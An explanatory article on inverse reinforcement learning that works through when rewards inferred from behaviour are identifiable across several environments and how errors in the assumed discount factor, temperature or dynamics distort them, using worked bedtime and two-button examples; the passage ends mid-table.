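# How errors in the assumed discount, rationality or dynamics affect rewards inferred from several environments

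## What a learner must assume to infer a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner has records of an agent's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it, which gives each state and action a number expressing how much the agent wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The observed agent is usually called the expert, even if it performs badly. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover a cost function from the controls that minimise it, and economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s.

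How much it matters that the inferred reward is correct depends on its use. An engineer who only wants a robot to copy a human driver can use a false reward if the robot still drives well. Someone who wants to know what a person cares about, or what that person would do in changed circumstances, needs the true reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this second use to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of econometric models: people revise their decision rules when economic policy changes, so a model of the old rules predicts the new behaviour badly. Their rewards, unlike their decision rules, should stay the same after the change.

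An expert's behaviour depends not only on its reward but also on where its actions lead, how much it cares about the future, and how reliably it picks the better option. A learner must assume something about all three to infer the reward, and a mistake in any of these assumptions can distort the result. In theory, observing the expert in several environments removes much of the ambiguity about the reward, but the theory requires the assumptions to be exactly right. How wrong the inferred reward can be when they are only nearly right is a separate question, which requires some definitions first.

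### The decision problem

The standard description of choice over time is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. For example, if someone decides every evening whether to go to bed early or stay up late, the states are "rested" and "tired", and the actions are "early" and "late".

The dynamics, written T(s'|s,a), are the probabilities of reaching each next state s' from state s after action a. Suppose an early night leads to a rested day with probability 0.9 and a late night with probability 0.2, whatever today's state. The reward r(s,a) might be high for staying up with friends and low for dragging oneself through a tired day. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward with each step of delay, so that the expert's total is

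r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

A reward ten days away keeps about 35 percent of its weight when γ = 0.9 and about 90 percent when γ = 0.99. From here on, "environment" means the states, actions, dynamics and the discount factor that the expert uses.

A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. If the expert always takes the best action, a learner can tell from its choices which action is best, but not by how much. A reward of zero everywhere also explains any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Stuart Russell pointed out in 1998 that inferring a reward from behaviour has no unique answer, even for a learner with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

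Much of the theory therefore assumes an expert who chooses with some noise. The expert maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus, at every step, of λ times the entropy of its choice, where entropy measures how random the choice is. The number λ is the temperature. Cao and colleagues write the solution in terms of a value function v(s), the total that the expert expects from state s onwards with the entropy bonus included, and an action value

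Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s'),

where the sum runs over next states. The entropy-regularised policy is then

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s)) / λ).

The expert has some chance of taking any action, and a higher chance of taking better ones. If one action is worth 1 more than another, an expert with λ = 1 takes it about 2.7 times as often. With λ = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to one, and with λ = 10 the expert takes the two actions almost equally often. As λ goes to zero, the policy approaches perfect maximisation.

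In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) offer a modest defence of the maximal causal entropy model as a description of human behaviour. In their example, a traveller can take a direct train route or one that is slightly faster, but only if they make every connection. A perfect planner might take the faster route, while a traveller who knows that mistakes happen may well prefer the direct one, and the entropy term roughly captures that caution. Boltzmann rationality, a closely related model, uses the same exponential rule but computes action values as if the expert would choose perfectly from the next step on. Most existing algorithms assume one of these two models or plain optimality.

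### What one environment leaves open

Taking logarithms in the policy formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s').

The learner can estimate the policy π by counting choices, but it cannot observe the value function v. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that, for any policy that gives every action a positive probability and any function v, exactly one reward produces that policy with v as its value function. The formula gives that reward.

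The rearrangement shows that a true reward must have this form. The other half of the proof is that every choice of v works. Let g(s) be the value function under the formula's reward minus the chosen v, divided by λ. At the state where g is smallest, g is at least γ times a weighted average of g over next states, which is at least γ times the minimum of g. Since γ is below 1, the minimum cannot be negative. By the same argument at the largest value, the maximum cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere.

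Back to the evenings. Suppose the person stays up late exactly half the time, rested or tired, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Two choices of v give these rewards:

| State and action | v = 0 in both states | v = 10 if rested, 0 if tired |
|---|---|---|
| rested, early | −0.69 | 1.21 |
| rested, late | −0.69 | 7.51 |
| tired, early | −0.69 | −8.79 |
| tired, late | −0.69 | −2.49 |

The person in the first column does not care about anything. The person in the second enjoys a late night 6.3 more than an early one, but also badly wants to be rested. These two desires cancel because going to bed early raises the chance of a rested day by 0.7, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. Both people therefore choose their bedtime at random with the same probabilities every evening, and no amount of watching them would tell them apart.

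A change of circumstances would tell the indifferent person and the night owl apart. Suppose a baby arrives, and the person now wakes up rested with probability 0.2 regardless of bedtime. The indifferent person still tosses a coin, but the night owl no longer has a reason to go to bed early and stays up late more than 99 percent of the time.

With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s), one for each state. Raising v by the same amount c in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, which doesn't change behaviour. The remaining n − 1 degrees of freedom are real ambiguity. Cao and colleagues also prove that a second environment with the same reward but a sufficiently different discount factor or dynamics can remove this ambiguity.

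This freedom is called potential shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that the best policy stays the same if we add φ(s) minus γ times φ of the next state to the reward, for any function φ of the state. (The paper uses the opposite sign, which is equivalent because φ is arbitrary.) The φ added in each new state cancels, after discounting, the amount subtracted one step earlier. The paper also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. The two columns of the table differ by exactly a potential-shaping term, with φ equal to the difference between the two choices of v. So by Theorem 1, the learner in one environment recovers the reward up to potential shaping.

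The terms that φ adds to the reward cancel between successive steps only at the original discount factor. When the reward is a number for each state and action, the learner has already averaged φ over next states using the original dynamics, so changing the dynamics also stops them cancelling, as happened when the baby arrived. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well. This allows another change that behaviour doesn't reveal, which they call S'-redistribution, where reward moves between the possible outcomes of an action while its expected value stays the same. This change isn't possible when the reward depends only on state and action, as in the setting of Cao and colleagues.

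Some algorithms choose v implicitly. Cao and colleagues observe that a popular family of maximum-entropy algorithms in effect takes v to be constant and λ to be 1. The reward is then log π(a|s), up to a constant, which amounts to assuming that the expert never looks ahead.

### Three quantities the learner takes as known

Besides v and the policy, the formula contains the temperature λ, the discount factor γ and the dynamics T. Cao and colleagues explicitly assume full knowledge of all three. The temperature converts choice frequencies into units of reward. If an expert picks one of two actions nine times in ten, the learner infers that the actions' values differ by 2.2 when λ is 1 and by 4.4 when λ is 2. The discount factor and the dynamics determine how much of an action's value the learner attributes to its consequences and how much to the action itself.

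Misspecification is a difference between what the learner assumes about the expert and what is true. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The true model maps the true reward to the observed policy, and the learner returns a reward that would produce the same policy under its assumed model. The assumed model is misspecified if it differs from the true one. By Theorem 1, data from a single environment cannot reveal this mistake, because for any γ, T and positive λ the learner assumes, each fully random policy has a reward that fits it perfectly.

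The discount factor is easy to get wrong. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and there may be no correct value, because much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, so no single γ fits. Artificial experts can pose a similar problem, because designers often pick γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to establish afterwards which value produced a given policy.

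Learners usually estimate the dynamics from data. The obvious estimate of T(s'|s,a) is the share of times that action a in state s led to s', which converges to the truth only if the expert keeps trying every action in every state. If the true probability is 0.9, the standard error after a hundred observations is 0.03. An action that the expert takes only once in a hundred visits to a state is observed about ten times in a thousand visits, which raises the standard error to roughly 0.09. More data does not help when the expert is wrong about the dynamics, because the formula needs the T that the expert plans with. Someone who wrongly believes that late nights do no harm will act on that belief, and a learner that uses the correct dynamics will misinterpret their behaviour.

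People differ in how carefully they choose, and the same person chooses more carefully when fresh than when exhausted, so a learner may assume the wrong temperature λ. It cannot correct this error using behaviour from one environment, because doubling both the reward and λ leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Estimating the behavioural model and the reward together does not remove the need for assumptions from outside the data. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about a learner that infers both from one data set and favours the simplest combination overall. Such a learner cannot separate the two, because degenerate combinations that get the reward wrong always remain available.

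### Measuring how wrong a reward is

Claiming that a small mistake causes a large error requires a measure of error. The obvious candidate is the Euclidean distance between the two rewards, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

The numerical distance between two rewards can be badly misleading. A reward of 0.01 for every early night and −0.01 for every late one is only 0.04 from its own negative over the four combinations of state and action, yet switching from one to the other changes the optimal policy from always going to bed early to never doing so. Doubling rewards of 10 and −10 produces a distance of 20 but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Shaping also distorts the measure, since the two columns of the table above are almost 12 apart although they describe the same behaviour. Numerical distance is still useful when a learner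 has to predict a noisy expert's choices rather than optimise on the expert's behalf. Such a learner needs the size of the reward as well as its direction, because scale affects how often the expert errs.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances that discard differences harmless for optimisation before comparing rewards. The standard version considers all rewards that differ from the given one by potential shaping or S'-redistribution, and takes the one with the smallest norm. It divides that reward by its norm to remove scale, does the same for the second reward, and halves the distance between the results. The outcome is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. The tiny reward and its negative are at distance 1, and the doubled reward is at distance 0 from the original.

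Skalse and Abate's formula gives a score of about 0.71 when two standardised rewards are exactly at right angles, although they treat 0.5 as roughly the score for unrelated rewards, by which they mean rewards that are nearly at right angles once standardised. A score of 0.5 means either that the standardised rewards are 60 degrees apart or that a meaningful reward is being compared with one under which all policies are equally good. In both cases the error is large, since the maximum score is 1.

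The main argument for the STARC distance is its link to loss. Suppose a learner switches from one policy to another because the second scores at least as well under the inferred reward. Measured by the true reward, the switch costs at most

U × (best possible total − worst possible total) × STARC distance,

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower bound with a different constant: for any two rewards, some switch of this kind really does cost an amount proportional to the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

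They also tested the link on small random environments with 32 states and four actions. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards, they compared each distance with the loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. A STARC distance with a slightly different standardising step had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures. Estimating the distance from samples in larger problems is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a copy that differed only by shaping was about 0.9 on a scale that runs to 2, although the true distance was 0. The method still ranked the candidate rewards correctly.

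STARC distances between rewards depend on the environment, because shaping depends on the discount γ and redistribution depends on the dynamics T. The rewards of the indifferent person and the night owl are at distance 0 under the original dynamics, but at distance 0.5 with the baby in the house. In transfer, an inferred reward is used in a new environment where nobody has observed the expert, and the relevant distance is the one for that new environment.

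One can also measure the damage in the new environment directly, as the true reward lost by following the best policy for the inferred reward instead of the best policy for the true one. Suppose the person is a night owl, but a learner has inferred that nothing matters to them. Every bedtime is then equally good under the inferred reward, so an assistant acting on it might send them to bed early every night, losing 6.3 in true reward each evening, or 63 in total after discounting. Mistaking an indifferent person for a night owl loses no true reward, because staying up makes no difference to them. This measure comes closest to what a user cares about, but it takes a lot of computation in large problems, and a poor score may be due to the optimiser rather than the inferred reward.

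Transfer can fail even when every assumption about the original environment is correct. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor changes at all, two rewards that explain the observed behaviour equally well can be as far apart as the STARC scale allows, provided that actions have some influence on what happens next. Their example uses very large shaping terms, so the result shows that such a gap is possible but gives little evidence about how large the gap typically is. Whether a learner would return such a reward depends on which v its algorithm selects, and the observed behaviour does not restrict that choice.

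## Theorems on when two environments determine the reward

In the earlier example, the baby's arrival helps by providing a second environment. Before the baby arrived, the learner could tell from the night owl's choices only that the pleasure of a late night and its harm the next day cancelled out. With the baby in the house, the choice depends on the pleasure alone. The log-odds of staying up (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a late night to that of an early one) are then 6.3, so with λ = 1 a late night is worth 6.3 more than an early one.

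Before the baby arrived, an early night must have had a later benefit worth 6.3, which cancelled that pleasure. An early night used to raise the chance of a rested day by 0.7, and the discount factor is 0.9, so being rested must have been worth 6.3 / (0.9 × 0.7) = 10 more than being tired. The learner now knows the original value function up to a constant and can compute the reward with the formula of Theorem 1.

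### Equating two formulas for one reward

Cao and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general theorem. Suppose two experts have the same reward and the same temperature, but expert 1 faces dynamics T₁ with discount factor γ₁, and expert 2 faces T₂ with γ₂. Theorem 1 expresses the reward through either expert's policy and value function, and the two expressions must agree:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s') = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s').

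The reward itself has dropped out. Collecting the policies on one side gives

[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')] = λ log(π₂(a|s) / π₁(a|s)).

The learner can compute the right-hand side from the observed choices and λ. The only unknowns are the two value functions, and the equation is linear in them. Each state-action pair gives one equation, so |S| states and |A| actions give |S| × |A| equations in 2|S| unknowns.

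These equations can never determine both value functions completely, because the usual constant c added to every reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂). The question is whether anything else can vary. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the condition

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) w₂(s') for every s and a

forces w₁ or w₂ to be constant. Each side is a potential-shaping term, so the definition requires that no shaping term, apart from a constant, leaves behaviour unchanged in both environments at once. Their Theorem 2 states that if two environments are value-distinguishing, then either no reward fits both experts or exactly one does, up to a constant.

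The definition is awkward to check because it concerns every possible pair of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a calculation. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the |S| × |S| matrices of transition probabilities, and let I be the identity matrix. Put I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, and stack these pairs for all the actions. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has

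rank = 2|S| − 1.

The rank is the number of independent equations. It can't reach 2|S|, because the equations never determine the constant. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, any two solutions differ only by the constant, so the learner can determine v₁, and hence the reward, up to a constant. If the rank is lower, v₁ and v₂ can also change in a way that still solves the equations and alters the reward by more than a constant, without changing either policy. The rank condition is therefore both necessary and sufficient, and Rolland and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the value-distinguishing property. The evenings before and after the baby give a 4 × 4 matrix of rank 3, which meets the condition. With three experts, the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

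Both groups tested their results on small simulated problems. Cao and colleagues used a random problem with 10 states, 5 actions and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, and searched for a reward numerically from six random starting points. Using the first expert alone, the search reproduced the policy almost perfectly but returned wrong rewards. With both experts, it consistently came close to the true reward, up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. They did not check whether the problem was value-distinguishing. Rolland and colleagues checked their own condition on 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and found a rank of 35 = 2 × 18 − 1 every time. This is expected, because an extra shaping term is unlikely to satisfy 90 equations with random coefficients by chance.

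In their gridworld, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 100 squares, and with probability α it lands on a random neighbouring square instead of making its chosen move. The reward depends on the square and the direction, with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. Two experts with the same discount factor of 0.9 but different noise levels, α = 0.4 and α = 0.2, satisfied the rank condition, and the algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant. It also did so when the noise was fixed and the discount factor varied.

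In all these tests, the learner received the experts' exact policies and the true dynamics. The results confirm the algebra, but they don't show what happens when an input is slightly wrong.

Theorem 2 allows for the possibility that no reward fits both experts. Some reward always fits when there is one environment, but two environments with several actions give more equations than unknowns. These equations can contradict one another, which would show that some assumption is wrong. The algorithm of Rolland and colleagues solves them by least squares, so it returns a reward even when they conflict. A user would have to check the leftover error to notice the contradiction.

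### Two discount factors in the same environment

The condition becomes simpler when the experts face the same dynamics T and differ only in their discount factors. A shaping term that leaves both experts' behaviour unchanged would then have to satisfy

v₁ − v₂ = Tₐ(γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂) for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the right-hand side can't either. In each state, every action must therefore lead to the same expected value of γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂. If the actions differ enough in where they lead, only a constant function has this property. In that case v₁ − v₂ is constant too, and since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, both v₁ and v₂ must be constant. Corollary 5 of Rolland and colleagues gives the exact condition for the actions to differ enough. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix that stacks the differences between the first action's transition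 matrix and each of the others has rank |S| − 1.

The evening example passes this test. The indifferent person stays up late half the time at any discount factor. The night owl also does so at γ = 0.9, but would stay up late on only 41 percent of evenings at γ = 0.95, because being rested the next day would count for more.

The corollary's condition is the same one under which a single expert identifies a reward that depends only on the state, so a learner who is certain that the reward doesn't depend on actions does not need a second discount factor. The condition also doesn't involve the sizes of γ₁ and γ₂, so discount factors of 0.9 and 0.900001 satisfy it just as well as 0.95 and 0.25. However, Cao and colleagues remark that the stability of the answer depends on the conditioning of the equations, which is separate from their rank.

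Cao and colleagues also proved a version for a classic control problem in which the action shifts a continuous state linearly, the noise is Gaussian and the reward is quadratic. In this problem, any two different discount rates are enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

### An example with two buttons

A smaller example has two states, A and B, and two buttons, also called A and B. Pressing a button always leads to the state with the same name. The true reward is 1 in state B and 0 in state A, whichever button the expert presses, and the temperature is 1.

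The learner considers rewards of the form

a × [in B] − c × [press B],

where each bracket equals 1 if its statement holds and 0 otherwise. Here a is the reward for being in B, and c is the cost of pressing button B. The true values are a = 1 and c = 0. This form loses no generality, apart from the usual constant. The experts below press B equally often in both states, which rules out a reward under which the cost of pressing depends on the state.

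Each button leads to the same state and carries the same penalty whether it is pressed in A or B, so being in B rather than A is worth exactly a. Pressing B brings that advantage one step later, discounted by γ, and incurs a penalty of c now, so the log-odds of pressing B are γa − c.

An expert with γ = 0.90 has log-odds of 0.90 and presses B 71.1 percent of the time. From this expert alone the learner obtains a single equation, 0.90a − c = 0.90, which many rewards satisfy:

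| Reward that fits the expert with γ = 0.90 | Predicted share of B presses at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| a = 0, c = −0.9: likes pressing B, indifferent to where it leads | 71.1% |
| a = 1, c = 0: likes being in B (the truth) | 72.1% |
| a = 2, c = 0.9: likes being in B twice as much, dislikes pressing B | 73.1% |

An expert with γ = 0.95 presses B 72.1 percent of the time, which gives 0.95a − c = 0.95. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.05a = 0.05, so a = 1 and c = 0. The learner has recovered the true reward, as Corollary 5 guarantees.

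A difference of one percentage point in how often the experts press a button separates the truth from the other two rows. With real observations, the learner would need about 16,000 presses from each expert before the difference between the experts reached twice its standard error. The algebra works with a difference this small as long as every number in it is exact.

### Parts of the reward that no expert reveals

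Some rewards remain ambiguous however many experts the learner observes. Suppose a person's state includes the weather, which they cannot affect. If we add 5 to their reward on every sunny day, their expected total rises by the same amount whatever they do, so they behave exactly as before. The same would be true in a rainier town. Economists call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Corollary 6 of Rolland and colleagues shows that if the state contains an exogenous variable, no number of experts identifies the reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment and affects everything else. Models in economics often contain exogenous variables, such as customer demand or stock market fluctuations.

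Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of corporate investment. The model has 400 states, which combine 20 levels of a firm's capital with 20 levels of its productivity. The firm chooses one of 20 investment rates, and productivity fluctuates on its own. They compared two environments, one where productivity shocks had a standard deviation of 0.02 and one where it was 0.04. The matrix had rank 552, below the 2 × 400 − 1 = 799 required for identification.

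The exogenous variable explains only a small part of this gap. It allows a separate constant for each of the 20 productivity levels, 19 more than the one that is always free. Another part arises because the environments differ only in their productivity shocks. Capital responds to investment the same way in both, so any shaping term that depends on capital alone leaves both firms' behaviour unchanged. To identify a given part of the reward, the experts need to face changes that bear on that part.

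A learner can make up for missing data by assuming more about the reward. If it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d given features, only the weights are unknown, and Theorem 7 of Rolland and colleagues gives the corresponding rank condition. In the investment model, the true reward is output plus capital after depreciation minus investment. Given these three features, the matrix has rank 803 = 2 × 400 + 3, and the learner recovers the reward exactly. This includes the additive constant, because no weighted sum of the features equals a nonzero constant in every state and action. However, the learner must have the right features, which is another assumption that can fail.

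### Transfer to a third environment

Often the learner needs only enough of the reward to predict or choose behaviour in one new environment. A single expert is enough if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that the logarithm of the observed policy can replace the reward when comparing policies in the expert's own environment, because any reward that fits the policy differs from this logarithm only by potential shaping. Comparing policies under a different discount factor or different dynamics generally requires further assumptions.

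Theorem 11 of Rolland and colleagues gives a condition for when experts observed in two environments are enough to find an optimal policy in a third. Adding a hypothetical expert in the third environment to the equations introduces |S| new unknowns, the values of that environment's states. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the new equations only determine those unknowns and add no information about the reward. Any reward that fits the first two experts then produces an optimal policy in the third environment. If the rank rises by more than |S|, at least one reward fits both observed experts but leads to a suboptimal policy in the third environment.

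The investment model passes this test even though its reward is far from identified. In a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6, the recovered reward gave the same policy as the true reward. Rolland and colleagues found something similar in a gridworld where wind, whose direction is exogenous, pushes the agent one extra square. Observing more experts under different wind distributions narrowed down the reward until there were four experts, and adding more didn't narrow it further. With four or more experts, the recovered reward produced the right policy under a new wind distribution. They conjecture that the number four reflects how many wind directions are possible.

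Rolland and colleagues prove that two discount factors in the same environment suffice to predict behaviour under a third if the transition matrix of some action commutes with those of all the others. This means that the order in which the agent takes that action and any other doesn't affect where it is likely to end up. Without this condition, two discount factors may not be enough. In their counterexample with three states and two actions, both actions have the same chance of reaching the third state from any given state, and two discount factors give a rank of 4 instead of the 5 needed for identification. Adding a third discount factor raises the rank to the required 8 = 3 × 3 − 1, so three discount factors identify the reward. The condition isn't necessary, though, since two discount factors were enough to predict behaviour under a third in the windy gridworld, where the actions don't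 commute at the edges of the grid.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a weaker standard than exact transfer. They require the best behaviour under the recovered reward to be within ε of optimal under the true reward, for every set of dynamics in a chosen collection.

### Letting the learner choose the environments

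The theorems so far take the environments as given, but an experimenter can sometimes choose them, as a psychologist does when building mazes for a mouse. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much this choice helps. They assume that experts always act optimally, with no entropy term in their objective, and that the reward depends only on the state. In this setting, a learner can recover the reward at best up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

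A learner that can impose any dynamics first finds the best state by pairing up the states and letting the expert either stay in its current state or move to the partner. Each round halves the number of candidates, and a similar procedure finds the worst state. In every other state s, the learner then offers the expert a choice between staying in s for ever and accepting a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The choice shows whether the reward of s is above or below the average reward of the gamble, and by adjusting α the learner closes in on the indifference point for all states in parallel. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.001, about 30 environments are enough.

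Each option in the gamble gives a constant average reward from the next step onwards, so the expert's preference between the two doesn't depend on its discount factor, and the learner doesn't need to know it. The procedure depends more on the assumption that the expert chooses perfectly. A single mistaken choice sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining range, and no later step corrects it.

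Most experimenters have less control than this. For a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining candidate rewards. They tested an approximation on mazes of 10 × 10 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The best of many attempts with a single maze left an error above 5. In these tests, the learner did rely on knowing the discount factor, which was 0.8.

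Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the choice of environments to entropy-regularised experts. Their learner first observes the expert under each available set of dynamics, then selects the dynamics expected to provide the most new information. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from directions of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal, so collecting more data does not reduce it. This second part corresponds to a failure of Theorem 11's rank condition.

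In a test on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and a varied set of 10 dynamics, the learner saw 100 demonstrations and then had to act under 1,000 unseen dynamics. Its worst loss averaged 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one set of dynamics, and 0.03 when it chose among the ten. In another test, on 100 random mazes, a learner that actively chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The active learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that the squares within reach are all equally rewarding.

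### What each result takes as given

The tests for identification require less information than the recovery of the reward itself.

| Result | Needed for the test | Also needed to recover the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two environments: rank 2\|S\| − 1 | T₁, T₂, γ₁, γ₂ | both policies, λ |
| Same dynamics, two discount factors | T, and that γ₁ and γ₂ differ | both policies, γ₁, γ₂, λ |
| Exogenous variable | that actions never affect it | recovery is impossible |
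| Reward built from features | T₁, T₂, γ₁, γ₂, the features | both policies, λ |
| Transfer to a third environment | dynamics and discount factors of all three | both observed policies, λ |
| Amin and Singh, any dynamics allowed | none | T, strictly optimal choices |
| Amin and Singh, limited set | none | T, γ, strictly optimal choices |
| Villin and colleagues | T | λ, the features, the number of steps |

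Every result in the table assumes that these quantities are exact, although Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the rank test for estimated dynamics. The two-expert theorems also assume that the experts share one reward and one temperature. If one expert chooses more carefully than the other, the equations need a separate λ for each.

The form of the noise matters too. Rolland and colleagues show that replacing the entropy term with any other strongly convex function of the policy leaves the rank condition unchanged but changes the recovered reward, because the learner then converts choice probabilities into values differently. The result does not extend to experts who pick the best action with a fixed probability and otherwise choose at random, because their choices reveal no more about the strength of a preference than a perfect maximiser's do.

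Passing a test for identification is no evidence that the inputs are right. The temperature appears in none of the rank conditions, and the condition for two discount factors depends only on the dynamics. In the two-button example, a learner who believes the experts' discount factors are 0.90 and 0.99 passes the same test as one who knows they are 0.90 and 0.95.

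## Worst-case theorems on small modelling errors in one environment

A learner who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the expert uses 0.91 cannot detect the mistake from one environment. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner with the wrong discount factor or dynamics is not guaranteed to find a reward with exactly the right optimal policies. A year later they proved that, however small the error in either, a reward that fits the expert's behaviour perfectly can rank policies very differently from the true reward. In the 2023 paper they had presumed that a small error would still lead to similar policies.

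### What robustness requires

Skalse and Abate call the learner's assumed model ε-robust to misspecification with the true model if four conditions hold:

1. If one reward produces a policy under the assumed model and another produces the same policy under the true model, the two rewards are at most ε apart.
2. Any two rewards that produce the same policy under the assumed model are at most ε apart.
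3. Every policy that the true model can produce fits some reward under the assumed model.
4. The two models are different.

Condition 1 is the main requirement. The reward the learner returns must be within ε of the true reward, whatever the true reward is and whichever fitting reward the learner picks. Condition 2 requires the same accuracy when the assumed model is correct. Without it, a model under which rewards more than ε apart produce the same behaviour could count as robust merely because the true model never produces that behaviour.

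Their Theorem 1 gives a simpler test for models under which any two rewards that produce the same policy also rank all policies the same way. The entropy-regularised and Boltzmann models both have this property. Such a model is ε-robust if and only if the expert always behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the expert's true reward.

A wrong temperature passes this test with ε = 0, because it only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Theorems 3.2 and 3.4 of the 2023 paper establish this for the Boltzmann and entropy-regularised models. They also show that no other error is harmless if the learner needs the whole ranking of policies to be right. Skalse and Abate explain this tolerance by arguing that a useful continuous model has to respond to the scale of the reward somewhere, because one that ignored scale would have to predict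 the same policy for every reward.

A learner who only needs the right optimal policies can get them despite larger modelling errors. Theorem 3.1 of Skalse and Abate shows that assuming a Boltzmann expert gives the right optimal policies whenever the real expert takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. This includes an expert who takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random, even though the Boltzmann model describes that expert's mistakes badly. The model of a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any misspecification.

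### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem using a three-state environment. The expert starts in s₀ and can either go straight to s₂ or visit s₁ on the way. Suppose we add 180 to the reward for the step into s₁ and subtract 200 from the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂. At a discount factor of 0.90, the loss of 200 is worth 180 at s₀, so the two changes cancel and the expert behaves as before.

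At a discount factor of 0.91, the repayment counts as 182, which lowers the detour's value by 2. If the detour was better by 1 at 0.90, the direct route is now better by 1. A larger loan would reverse a stronger preference, and the behaviour of an expert with a discount factor of 0.90 is consistent with a loan of any size.

In general, suppose the expert's discount factor is γ but the learner assumes g. The learner believes that it can add φ(s) minus g times the expected φ of the next state without changing anything that matters. We can split this addition into two parts:

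φ(s) − g Σ T(s'|s,a) φ(s') = [φ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) φ(s')] + (γ − g) Σ T(s'|s,a) φ(s').

The part in brackets is potential shaping at the true discount factor, so it is harmless. The rest is a spurious reward for reaching states where φ is high. It is proportional to the error γ − g, but also to φ, which can be arbitrarily large.

In the evening example, a person who enjoys a late night 1 more than an early one, does not mind being tired, and has a discount factor of 0.91 stays up late 73 percent of the time when λ = 1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 can explain this by supposing that being rested is worth any amount M, as long as it also supposes that late nights are more enjoyable by 0.63M. Each row of the table fits the behaviour perfectly under the learner's assumptions.

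| Inferred worth of being rested, M | Inferred pleasure of a late night | Advantage of staying up late under the inferred reward at γ = 0.91 | STARC distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 64 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 200 | 127 | −0.4 | 1 |

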